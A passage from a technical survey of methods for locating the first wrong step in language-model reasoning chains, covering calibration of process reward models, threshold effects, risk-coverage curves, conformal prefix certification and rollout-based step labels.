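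| Detector | Labelled solutions used | Step AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 0.940 | 0.122 | 0.211 |
| Base model | 100 | 0.940 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 100 | 0.954 | 0.051 | 0.012 |
| FuturixAI judge | 0 | 0.972 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| FuturixAI judge | 100 | 0.972 | 0.041 | 0.011 |

Calibration greatly reduced ECE but did not change AUROC. All three detectors then had almost the same ECE, although their AUROCs and Brier scores still differed. Agnihotri and Kapoor therefore don't use ECE to decide which detector is better.

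The paper doesn't explain how it labels steps after the first error, but it seems to drop them. ProcessBench's chains contain about 25,700 steps, and the evaluation covers 16,548. About 8,150 of these belong to error-free chains, which leaves fewer than four steps for each of the 2,221 chains with an error. First errors tend to come early, so this is about the number we would expect if each chain were cut off at its first error. About 13% of the steps would then be wrong, and assigning every step that probability would give a Brier score of 0.116. The base model's uncalibrated scores had a slightly worse Brier score, despite an AUROC of 0.940.

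A judge that is well calibrated on one set of problems may not be on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor also used the judge's probability that a final answer is correct as a reward for training a small model. They had calibrated this probability on other models' answers to problems of mixed difficulty. On problems that the small model mostly failed, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

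### Which event the probability refers to

A score can be a good estimate of one probability and a bad estimate of another. Suppose each step of a chain has a 10% chance of being wrong if every earlier step is right. At step 8, counting from 1, three different numbers are then correct answers to three different questions:

- The probability that step 8 is wrong, given that the first seven are right, is 0.10.
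- The probability that step 8 is the first error is 0.9⁷ × 0.10 = 0.05, because the first seven steps also have to be right.
- The probability that the chain has gone wrong by step 8 is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57.

A detector that outputs 0.10 at every step is perfectly calibrated under first-error-only labels, which include a step only if every earlier step is correct. Under cumulative labels, the same output is far too low at step 8.

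The probability that the chain will still reach the right answer is also different from the probability that a step is correct. Step 4 of the shop chain is correct, but by then the chain will probably end on the wrong answer, 63. Step 1 is false, but the probability of success after it is still 0.4 if the model would correct its mistake in four out of ten continuations.

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) found in *Know What You Don't Know* that process reward models often overestimate the chance of reaching the right answer. They had six language models write eight chains per problem and sampled eight rollouts after every step. They labelled each point in a chain with the share of its rollouts that reached the right answer, including points after the first error, so the data don't mark where that error is. The problems came from MATH500, a subset of MATH, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME,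 a harder American competition.

| Model writing the chains | Problems | ECE, before → after correction | Brier, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.241 → 0.069 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.148 → 0.083 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.194 → 0.003 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.414 → 0.069 |

Before correction, the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were much too high when read as probabilities of success. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, overestimates account for 97% of the squared error. But some of these scores may have been reasonable estimates of whether the steps were valid. Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of AIME problems, so it has almost no chance of success even after a flawless opening step. Park and colleagues point out that the process reward model has no information about which model will continue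 the chain.

Fine-tuning the process reward model on rollouts for 500 MATH training problems corrected the scores. The fine-tuned model estimates several quantiles of the success probability instead of one value. For the 10% quantile, the training loss penalises an estimate that is too high nine times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount. This pushes the estimate down to a level that the true probability should exceed about 90% of the time.

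Simpler corrections, such as temperature scaling and isotonic regression, worked less well, particularly on AIME. They apply the same curve to every score, so a 0.8 gets the same correction on an easy problem as on a hard one. The fine-tuned model can also use the text, including, according to the researchers, the type of question and the position of the step. It may therefore have improved calibration partly by learning that certain problems and positions have lower success rates.

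The near-perfect result for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME is also less impressive than it looks, because predicting failure every time would give an ECE of about 0.004 if continuations succeed about as rarely as whole attempts. A probe can likewise be well calibrated and still miss most unrecoverable chains. After the correction, two of the six models got worse on MATH500 when measured by a variant of ECE that weights all bins equally.

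Still, the correction was useful for deciding how many attempts to make at a problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, getting at least one success with probability C takes log(1 − C)/log(1 − p) attempts. For C = 0.99, that is 7 attempts when p is 0.5 and 44 when p is 0.1. In Park and colleagues' test on MATH500, the original scores were so high that Llama-3.2-1B made only about one attempt per problem and reached 22.8% accuracy. With the corrected scores, it made about 41 attempts on average and reached 46.2%, close to the 47.6% it reached by always making 64.

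*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) replaces quantile regression with a method based on optimal transport, which ensures that the estimates never decrease as the quantile rises. The method further improved calibration for process reward models whose scores already ranked steps reliably.

### Adding a reliability estimate

Success rates measured from a few rollouts are noisy. If half of all possible continuations succeed, a sample of 16 can easily contain 6 or 10 successes. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, therefore trained a process reward model to output two numbers for each step: an estimated success probability μ and a reliability κ. Together they describe a beta distribution over possible success rates, with mean μ and standard deviation

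σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

The training loss is low when this distribution makes the observed number of successes out of 16 likely. A second term penalises a high κ when μ is far from the observed share of successes.

To decide where to restart a doubtful solution, Li and colleagues look for the earliest step at which μ − σ falls below 0.3. This first-crossing rule takes reliability into account. A step with μ = 0.45 fails if κ is 4, because σ is then 0.22, but passes if κ is 99, because σ is then only 0.05.

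The reliability estimate helped more with choosing solutions than with finding errors. On visual reasoning problems with 16 candidate solutions each, average accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the base model, than with an ordinary process reward model trained on the same data. Part of this gain may come from tuning, because the selection rule had two extra settings, whose values were chosen from 15 combinations. On VisualProcessBench, a test of finding wrong steps, F1 changed by −0.6 to +1.2 points.

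The two tasks also use different labels. Training labels every step, including those after an error, by the success of its rollouts. VisualProcessBench uses human judgements of each step, and its F1 covers all steps except neutral ones, so it doesn't isolate the first error. The study reports neither ECE nor the Brier score. Its evidence that κ is calibrated is indirect. Removing the second loss term lowered selection accuracy by about one point.

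### How a threshold acts along a chain

Suppose a detector raises false alarms independently on 5% of correct steps, as in the earlier example, and flags 80% of first errors. The first-crossing rule then flags 1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46% of correct 12-step chains.

If a chain's first error is at step k, the rule locates it only if the detector accepts the k − 1 steps before it and then flags step k:

P(correct location) = (1 − FPR)ᵏ⁻¹ × TPR

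If the first error is at step 8, the rule finds it in 56% of chains (0.95⁷ × 0.8 = 0.56). In another 30%, the rule stops too early at a correct step, and in the remaining 14% the detector accepts the wrong step.

Now suppose that a higher threshold reduces false alarms to 1% of correct steps but catches only 60% of first errors.

| Outcome | Lower threshold (5% / 80%) | Higher threshold (1% / 60%) |
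|---|---|---|
| First error at step 2 located | 76% | 59% |
| First error at step 8 located | 56% | 56% |
| First error at step 16 located | 37% | 52% |
| Correct 4-step chains flagged | 19% | 4% |
| Correct 12-step chains flagged | 46% | 11% |

The lower threshold is better than the higher one at locating early errors but worse at locating late ones. They locate errors at step 8 equally well, but the higher threshold raises far fewer false alarms on correct chains. If every erroneous chain had its first error at step 8 and every correct chain had 12 steps, ProcessBench's F1 would be 55 with the lower threshold and 69 with the higher one.

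In practice, false alarms are probably not independent. A detector that misreads a solution's notation might flag many of its steps. With a false alarm rate of 5% per step, a detector could flag anywhere from 5% of correct 12-step chains, if it flags every step in those chains, to 60%, if it never flags more than one step per chain. Researchers therefore need to measure the false alarm rate for whole chains as well as for steps. Conformal methods can set thresholds with statistical guarantees for whole chains without assuming that steps are independent.

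A threshold chosen on short chains may not suit longer ones. When Zheng and colleagues tested two process reward models from Skywork on ProcessBench, they chose the threshold that gave each model its highest F1 on GSM8K and used it for all four datasets. The larger model scored 70.8 on GSM8K but only 21.0 on Omni-MATH, where chains average about eight steps, compared with five on GSM8K. The GSM8K score benefits from a threshold chosen on the same test data. But the threshold can't explain the whole drop, because Math-Shepherd's score also fell, from 47.9 to 23.8, and its threshold wasn't tuned on GSM8K. Choosing a threshold for each dataset on separate chains would show how much of the drop comes from the threshold and how much from harder problems.

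Results for the FuturixAI judge also suggest that one threshold may not suit every dataset. After Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labelled solutions to fit the calibration and the threshold, F1 fell from 85.8 to 81.6 on GSM8K but rose from 70.5 to 73.6 on OlympiadBench. Average F1 rose only from 77.0 to 77.2 even though ECE fell from 0.073 to 0.011, so better calibrated scores did little to help the judge locate first errors.

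A low ECE over all steps can also hide poor calibration in parts of a chain. Suppose a chain has equally many early and late steps, and a detector scores every step 0.2. If 10% of the early steps and 30% of the late steps are wrong, the overall ECE is zero, but the score is 0.1 too high for early steps and 0.1 too low for late ones. Poor calibration is especially easy to miss on late steps in long chains, because there are few of them. A gap of 0.2 on 5% of the steps adds at most 0.01 to ECE, so even the judge's ECE of 0.011 doesn't rule out poor calibration there. Neither Park and colleagues nor Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE by step number or chain length. Both calibration and false-alarm rates need to be checked by step number and chain length before anyone relies on a single threshold.

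Fitting a separate calibration curve or threshold for each step number could correct these problems, but it would also give the detector information about the step's position, which can raise its pooled AUROC. A step-number baseline fitted on the same labelled chains would measure that effect.

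## Risk-coverage and guaranteed prefixes

A system can act on only a detector's most confident predictions and pass the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of predictions the system acts on, and selective risk is the error rate among them. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the confidence threshold changes.

### The area under the curve

Suppose a detector names the first error in five chains. In order of confidence, its answers are right, right, wrong, right and wrong.

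| Predictions kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Wrong and kept, out of all five | 0 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |

The area under the curve is the average of the five selective risks, 0.197, and lower is better. The best ordering puts both wrong answers last and has an area of 0.13. Random orderings have an average area of 0.4, because at any coverage a random subset of the predictions has the same expected error rate as the full set.

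The area therefore depends on both how often the predictions are wrong and how well the confidence scores rank them, as *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, points out. If three of the five answers are wrong, even a perfect ranking has an area of 0.287. If only one is wrong, random rankings average 0.2. Random ranking has the lower area even though it is uninformative, so areas from different datasets cannot be compared.

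Some researchers subtract the best possible area to remove this effect. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this excess area still depends on accuracy. With five predictions, a random ranking has an average excess area of 0.16 if one prediction is wrong, 0.27 if two are and 0.31 if three are.

They also object that the area gives too much weight to confident mistakes. In the example, a wrong answer adds 0.457 to the area if it is in first place and 0.04 if it is in last. Their alternative averages the bottom row of the table, which divides by all predictions instead of only those kept. Moving a wrong answer up one place then always adds 0.04. On five of the six datasets they tested, this change substantially altered the ranking of confidence scores.

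*UtilityBench* (2026) points to another limitation. The area depends only on the order of right and wrong predictions, not on how serious each mistake is. Like exact-step accuracy, it counts a missed error and a wrong location equally.

### When the range of coverage changes the result

The area also depends on how much of the curve it covers, which affected the reading of a result in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026). The paper tested a low-compute way to predict whether a model's final answer is right. After each step, the model completes the solution five times. The entropy of the five answers measures how much they disagree, and is zero if they all match. The method flags a chain if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 from one step to the next.

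In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 300 GSM8K problems, 221 chains (73.7%) got the flag. Of these, 68.8% had the right answer, compared with 63.0% of all chains. Selecting the same number of chains by lowest final-step entropy gave 65.2%. The flag looked better at this coverage, but the reported areas were almost the same, at 0.311 for the flag and 0.313 for final-step entropy.

*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) preregistered a reproduction of the study and ran four models on the full GSM8K test set and MATH500. The main finding replicated. With the same Qwen model, flagged chains were more accurate than the others by 9.6 points on GSM8K and 27.5 points on MATH500.

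Cochran did not reproduce the flag's advantage over final-step entropy. In a comparison outside the registered plan, final-step entropy had a lower area than the flag in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset when he used the whole curve, and in six when he stopped at 73.7% coverage. Zhao's paper doesn't state which range it uses. The table gives the areas for four of the combinations.

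| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Whole curve (flag / entropy) | Up to 73.7% coverage (flag / entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 0.131 / 0.126 | 0.110 / 0.119 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 84.6% | 0.123 / 0.127 | 0.114 / 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 50.5% | 0.417 / 0.330 | 0.392 / 0.296 |
| Mistral 7B, MATH500 | 8.5% | 0.885 / 0.875 | 0.876 / 0.865 |

For Llama on GSM8K, the better signal changes with the range of coverage measured, so the choice depends on how many answers the user intends to keep. About half of Llama's chains have the flag, and the flag cannot rank the rest. A system that relies on the flag and keeps more than half of the answers must therefore choose among the unflagged chains at random, while final-step entropy can still rank them. Over the last 26.3% of coverage, the areas imply an average selective risk of about 0.19 for the flag and 0.15 for entropy.

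Accuracy strongly affects the area, as the last row shows. Final-step entropy is better at ranking Mistral's MATH500 answers than Qwen's GSM8K answers, with an AUROC of 0.701 against 0.606. But the area is 0.875 for Mistral and 0.127 for Qwen, because Mistral gets most of its problems wrong.

Cochran's comparison may favour entropy because he scored the majority answer among the last five completions, and the final-step entropy comes from the same five. On a sample of 100 MATH500 problems, scoring the chain's own answer instead lowered entropy's AUROC from 0.772 to 0.698. The flag's AUROC stayed at 0.541, so entropy still performed much better.

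### Keeping steps, chains or openings

Both entropy studies keep or reject whole answers. With step scores, a system could instead keep single steps or the opening part of a chain. The steps of the shop chain had scores of 0.05, 0.40, 0.20, 0.55, 0.10 and 0.70. A system that keeps every step scoring below 0.3 would keep steps 0, 2 and 4, although step 2 repeats the false number of pencils. With the same threshold, a system that keeps only whole chains would reject this chain and lose the correct step 0. One that keeps the opening part would keep only step 0.

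Choosing how many opening steps to keep amounts to locating the first error, because the longest correct opening ends just before it. A system that keeps steps 0 to k − 1 and stops has in effect named step k as the first error, and one that keeps the whole chain has in effect answered "no error". *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) makes the same connection. An opening that contains an error still contains it when more steps are added, so judging whether each opening is correct is equivalent to finding the first error.

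This property also makes it easier to guarantee a low error rate. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) seeks guarantees on the selective risk of whole chains, but this risk can rise or fall as the threshold is loosened. In the five-prediction example, it falls from 1/3 to 1/4 when the system keeps a fourth prediction. Conformal risk control, a standard method for choosing thresholds with a guarantee, requires a loss that never falls as the threshold is loosened, so it does not apply directly to this risk.

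*Certified by Abstention* instead uses a Clopper–Pearson bound, an upper confidence limit on an error rate. For a threshold fixed in advance, this bound requires at least 59 accepted calibration chains, even if all of them are correct, to show with 95% confidence that at most 5% of accepted chains are wrong.

### How CROP chooses a threshold

*Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes* introduces CROP, a method that applies conformal risk control to the opening part of a chain, called its prefix. It works with any detector that was fixed before calibration:

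1. The detector gives every step an error score. Let Rₜ be the score of the t-th step.
2. For a threshold λ, the retained prefix is the longest opening in which no score is above λ. Its length is M(λ) = max{m : Rₜ ≤ λ for every t ≤ m}.
3. The contamination loss L(λ) is 1 if the retained prefix contains a step labelled wrong, and 0 otherwise.
4. CROP calculates this loss on n labelled calibration chains. From a list of thresholds fixed beforehand, it picks the largest λ for which (1 + Σᵢ Lᵢ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the target.
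5. It applies this λ to new chains. If no threshold meets the target, it keeps nothing.

On the shop chain, a threshold of 0.3 keeps only step 0, so the loss is 0. A threshold of 0.5 keeps steps 0 to 2, which include the error, so the loss is 1. Raising the threshold further cannot shorten the prefix, so the error stays in it. The loss therefore never decreases as the threshold rises, as conformal risk control requires.

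The probability that a new chain's retained prefix contains a labelled error is guaranteed to be at most α. With 99 calibration chains and α = 0.05, at most 4 of them may have a labelled error in their retained prefix, because (1 + 4)/100 = 0.05. The added 1 counts the new chain as if its retained prefix also contained an error.

This works because all 100 chains, including the new one, can be ranked by the lowest threshold at which each chain's prefix contains an error. At most 4 calibration chains fail at the chosen λ, so if the new chain also fails there, it must be among the 5 lowest. The chains are assumed to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, so the probability that the new chain is among those 5 is at most 5%. A 5% target requires at least 19 calibration chains, and with exactly 19, none may fail.

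### What the guarantee leaves open

The 5% is an average over all chains, and a chain without an error cannot fail. Only about 14% of the chains in CROP's two main datasets, Arithmetic and GSM8K, contain an error. Among those, the retained prefix included the error 30% to 38% of the time, depending on whether the error was early, in the middle or late. The failure rate was also higher for long chains, at 9.7% for those of ten or more steps compared with 2.8% for those of two to five.

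Average guarantees can fail in other settings for the same reason. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a single threshold for multiple-choice questions exceeded its error limit in up to 47% of trials after the mix of question groups changed. Setting thresholds by group removed the observed violations for two of three models on one benchmark, but the share of questions those models answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points.

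The new chains must also resemble the calibration chains. When the CROP researchers trained and calibrated a detector on Arithmetic and applied it to GSM8K, the failure rate rose to 14.8%. The guarantee covers only labelled errors, so if an annotator overlooks a mistake, a prefix containing it counts as clean.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that applies only to runs already known to have failed, in groups of cooperating agents. The guarantee concerns the decisive error, the earliest one from which the agents cannot recover. The method removes steps from the start and end of the record and returns an unbroken sequence of steps that contains the decisive error with, for example, 90% probability. The guarantee holds even with a poor detector, but the sequence may then be nearly the whole record, whereas a poor detector in CROP leads to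 very short prefixes.

### Why AUROC doesn't determine the length kept

The CROP paper proves by example that detectors with equal AUROC can keep different numbers of steps. In the example, every chain has two correct steps followed by a wrong one. Detector A scores them 0.7, 0.0 and 0.8, and detector B scores them 0.0, 0.4 and 0.8. Both rank the wrong step highest, so both have an AUROC of 1. The available thresholds are 0.5 and 0.9. At 0.9, both detectors keep the error in every chain, so CROP has to choose 0.5. Detector A then keeps no steps, because its first score is above 0.5, while detector B keeps two.

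This example depends on the short list of thresholds. If the list included 0.75, both detectors would keep two steps. In general, if a detector's pooled AUROC is 1, some threshold separates all the wrong steps from all the correct ones.

The difference can persist with any list of thresholds when AUROC is below 1. Suppose every chain has four correct steps and then a wrong one, which both detectors score 0.8. Each detector scores one correct step 0.9 and the others 0.1. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, because AUROC doesn't depend on where in the chain the false alarm occurs. If the 0.9 is on the first step, every threshold that excludes the error keeps no steps. If it is on the fourth, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the first three.

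### Results on six datasets

The CROP researchers compared several detectors on six datasets with a 5% target. The table shows the average share of each chain that the detectors kept, with step AUROC in brackets. "Surface features" is a simple classifier that uses step position, length and counts of symbols. The process reward model is Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The detector in the last column combines the reward model's score with the surface features and measures of the language model's uncertainty.

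| Dataset | Random scores | Surface features | Process reward model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 62.0% | 77.5% (0.82) | 97.5% (0.94) | 97.1% (0.97) |
| GSM8K | 27.2% | 39.8% (0.71) | 81.7% (0.87) | 63.1% (0.88) |
| ProcessBench | 9.8% | 10.6% (0.71) | 46.7% (0.88) | 42.4% (0.89) |
| Math-Shepherd | 2.5% | 7.8% (0.66) | 1.0% (0.45) | 28.1% (0.99) |
| PRMBench | 8.7% | 16.2% (0.78) | 4.8% (0.80) | 21.8% (0.83) |
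| PRM800K | 20.5% | 89.0% (0.99) | 67.2% (0.93) | 89.5% (0.99) |

The combined detector has a higher AUROC than the process reward model on GSM8K but keeps much less of each chain. The same happens on ProcessBench, by a smaller margin. A user who wants to reuse the correct opening of a chain would choose the wrong detector if they relied on AUROC.

The share kept also depends on how common errors are. Random scores keep 62% on Arithmetic, where only about 8% of chains contain an error. So these percentages, like areas under the risk-coverage curve, are comparable only within a row. The surface features do very well on PRM800K, probably because the first wrong step in a chain there is usually the last step.

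On PRMBench, the process reward model keeps less than random scores do, despite an AUROC of 0.80. The spacing of the thresholds may be partly responsible. The researchers used thresholds spaced 0.01 apart, and the model's failure rate was 0.6%, far below the 5% target. The next threshold must have missed the target during calibration, so more closely spaced thresholds would probably have let the model keep more.

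### Keeping a prefix instead of a whole chain

The researchers also used the same detectors to keep or reject whole chains, with a separately calibrated threshold. At the 5% target, keeping prefixes instead of whole chains raised the share of steps kept from 95.8% to 97.2% on Arithmetic and from 77.9% to 81.6% on GSM8K. At a 2.5% target on GSM8K, the whole-chain method kept slightly more steps than the prefix method (56.4% versus 54.2%), but the difference was within the margin of error.

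These gains are small partly because most chains in the two datasets have no error, so keeping whole chains already works well. The advantage should be larger where errors are common. On PRMBench, where 96.4% of test chains contain an error, a system that keeps only whole chains with a 5% target could keep at most about 8.6% of them: the 3.6% without an error plus the 5% with one that the target allows. CROP kept 21.8% of the average chain.

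The researchers tested whether the prefixes were useful by giving them to four language models, which then solved the problems again. Accuracy was higher with the prefix than with the best alternative (the question alone, the full chain or the whole-chain rule) in five of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gain was 5.5 points, for a DeepSeek model on Arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with the prefix on both datasets, possibly because a model from the same family had written the chains and Llama 3.1 8B tended to repeat that model's mistakes.

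On chains with a wrong answer and a labelled error, the models were about 6 points more accurate than with the question alone when the prefix ended before the error, and 20 points less accurate when it included the error. Output limits may account for some of the 6-point gain, because in four of the paper's examples the model given only the question ran out of space before it finished its answer.

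## Labels made by resampling the chain

The CROP experiment used step labels to choose the opening of a chain, then measured how often a language model could finish the problem from there. Researchers can also work in reverse, using the success rate to detect errors without reading the opening. If a model nearly always fails from a given opening, something in it has probably gone wrong. Checking these fresh continuations, called rollouts, requires only the right final answer, so it costs much less than paying annotators to judge whether each step is valid.

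### From rollouts to step labels

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) used rollouts to train process reward models without human labels. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. A model called the completer continues the chain several times from the end of each step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise. Using eight continuations per step, they labelled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

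Here are some made-up results for the shop chain:

| Rollouts start | Successes out of 8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| After step 0 (48 pens) | 8 | 1.00 | 1 |
| After step 1 (35 pencils) | 3 | 0.38 | 1 |
| After step 2 (48 pens and 35 pencils) | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After step 3 (83 items) | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| After step 4 (20 items taken) | 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| After step 5 (63 left) | 0 | 0.00 | 0 |

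Step 1 is false, but the completer corrects the mistake often enough for the step to get a hard label of 1. Step 3 is the first step with a hard label of 0.

Testing each step of an M-step chain with k rollouts takes kM rollouts. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced this number by bisection. They run rollouts from the middle of a chain with a wrong answer. If any rollout reaches the right answer, they search the second half for the error, and otherwise the first half. They keep halving until one step is left. This takes about k log₂ M rollouts, so a 32-step chain with eight rollouts per test needs 40 instead of 256. Luo and colleagues collected over 1.5 million step labels with a method built on this search. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) later used bisection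 on about 553,000 wrong solutions.

The search assumes that rollouts never succeed after an error and never all fail before one. On the shop chain, the first test could come after step 2, where two rollouts succeed. The search would then discard steps 0 to 2 and could no longer return step 1.

### Why this is a different target from the first invalid step

A model may repair an invalid step, as in the shop chain, or get stuck after a valid one. Suppose a step correctly turns a geometry problem into four equations that the model cannot solve. An annotator would accept the step, but every rollout from it would fail. A stronger completer might solve the equations, which would change the same step's label. *SCAN* (2025) attributes most errors in rollout labels to the limits of the completer.

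Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured how much this difference lowers scores on ProcessBench. They trained process reward models on rollout labels and the judge's labels for the same 860,000 solutions, and on human labels from PRM800K. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

| Training labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
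|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The model trained on rollout labels did best on easy problems and worst on the olympiad sets. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of the correct chains, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on the judge's labels. One likely reason is that the completer often fails on hard problems even after a valid step, so the model learns to reject valid steps.

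The clearest evidence comes from the 521 ProcessBench chains that reach the right answer despite a wrong step. A model trained on the Math-Shepherd labels found the wrong step in about 19 of them, and one trained on PRM800K found it in about 174. Rollouts are poorly suited to marking such steps as wrong, because the rest of the chain is itself a continuation that recovered from the error.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the solutions for which the judge and the rollouts gave the same location for the error, about 40% of the data. A model trained on these solutions did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the judge's labels.

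### Noise from a few rollouts

Even if recoverability is the intended target, a handful of rollouts measures it poorly. If the true chance of success is p and the rollouts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ:

| True chance of success | All 4 fail | All 8 fail | All 16 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 72% |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 25% | 32% | 10% | 1% |

With eight rollouts, a step that leaves a 10% chance of success gets a hard label of 0 almost half the time. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used 16 rollouts per step for training but 128 for the values it tested against. For a step with a 10% chance of success, increasing the rollouts from 16 to 128 reduces the standard deviation of the measured success rate from 7.5 to 2.7 percentage points.

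Adding rollouts can make hard labels agree less with human labels. Wang and colleagues labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and compared their labels with hard labels. Agreement was 86% with four rollouts and fell as they added more, because extra attempts give the completer more chances to reach the right answer from a wrong step. With enough rollouts, a hard label shows only whether the right answer is still reachable, which it is after most mistakes. Soft labels moved closer to the human labels as rollouts increased.

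Zhang and colleagues varied the share of successes required to label a step correct from 1/8 to 7/8, and performance on ProcessBench fell as the cutoff rose. A stricter cutoff removes some lucky successes, but it also marks more valid steps on hard problems as wrong.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that positive labels are noisiest when few of the resampled continuations succeed. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses the reward model's confidence to correct labels during training, and reports gains of up to 27 points in average F1 over models trained on the noisy labels.

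### Three kinds of failed chain

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tests whether probes can find the step where a chain of reasoning stops being recoverable. The researchers used the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, which reason at length before answering. Each model wrote 144,000 chains for 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The researchers split the chains at blank lines and merged the pieces until every step had at least 400 tokens.

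For each wrong chain, they ran eight rollouts from the problem alone, from the first two steps and from every second step after that. They repeated some of these tests with 16 rollouts. Let Vₜ be the chance that a continuation from the end of step t reaches the right answer. The best reachable value is the highest such chance from step t onwards:

V*ₜ = max{Vᵤ : u ≥ t}

The unrecoverable step is the first step at which V*ₜ is 0.1 or less. The paper calls it the "PIT step", after the "first pit" in *Self-Explore* (2024), where every sampled continuation had to fail. The 0.1 threshold allows one success in 16 rollouts, which is 0.0625. One success in eight is 0.125, which makes a step recoverable. In the shop chain, the success after step 4 therefore moves the unrecoverable step to step 5. The first invalid step is still step 1, and the first step with no successes is step 3.

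The definition divides wrong chains into three types. In a capability gap, the value is 0.1 or less before the model writes anything. In a near miss, the value stays above 0.1 to the end. The remaining chains become unrecoverable partway through.

| | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong chains | 28,699 | 24,871 |
| Capability gaps | 56% | 53% |
| Chains with an unrecoverable step | 39% | 38% |
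| Near misses | 5% | 9% |

These shares depend on the rollouts, which the researchers limited to 4,096 tokens each, while the original chains had a budget of about 16,000. Rollouts from the start of a problem may have run out of tokens, so the model may be able to solve some of the problems counted as capability gaps.

### A calibrated probe that misses most failures

Subhnil and colleagues first trained a "confidence probe" to predict from the hidden states whether a chain's final answer is right. On new problems, it had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work and where the final answer appears, reached 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model. The gap was about 0.035 in both cases, less than the 0.05 minimum they had set in advance for saying that a probe uses information in the hidden states.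 Adding the probe's score to the text features still raised the classifier's AUROC by about 0.04.

These figures concern the final answer, not the location of an error. Like other pooled scores, they come mostly from comparing attempts at different problems.

The probe was well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.014 for the 4B model and 0.024 for the 8B model. But with a cutoff of 0.5, it missed most of the wrong chains:

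| Type of wrong chain | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 72% | 80% |
| Chain with an unrecoverable step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

Good calibration doesn't prevent this. About 83% of the 8B model's chains are right, so most scores should be high. If 100 chains get a calibrated score of 0.8, about 20 of them will be wrong, and a cutoff of 0.5 will miss all of those.

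It is harder to explain why the probe misses chains with an unrecoverable step more often than near misses. The probe may be responding to whether the model has settled on an answer. In a near miss, the model can still reach the right answer, so it may not have settled on one, while a model committed to a wrong answer could look much like one that is right. Some of the difference might also come from the initial chance of success, the length of the chain, the position of the answer or the difficulty of the problem. After controlling for all four, Subhnil and colleagues still found a difference of 12.5 points for the 8B model and 3.7 for the 4B model. Only the first figure exceeds the 8 points they had set in advance as the smallest difference that would count.

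The researchers trained a second probe on the same hidden states, but used rollout success rates for wrong chains as labels. For the 8B model, the confidence probe scored a chain with an unrecoverable step above a near miss in 76% of pairs, and the second probe did so in 40%. By definition, near misses have higher success rates at the end, so training on those rates should push their scores up. The two probes also differed in other design choices, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

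The confidence probe missed capability gaps and chains with an unrecoverable step about equally often. A separate classifier, which used transcoder features from one completed wrong chain per problem, was better at telling the two apart. Its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.721, compared with 0.666 for the best baseline without internal activations. For the 4B model, its lead was 0.049, just under the required 0.05.

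### The length rule

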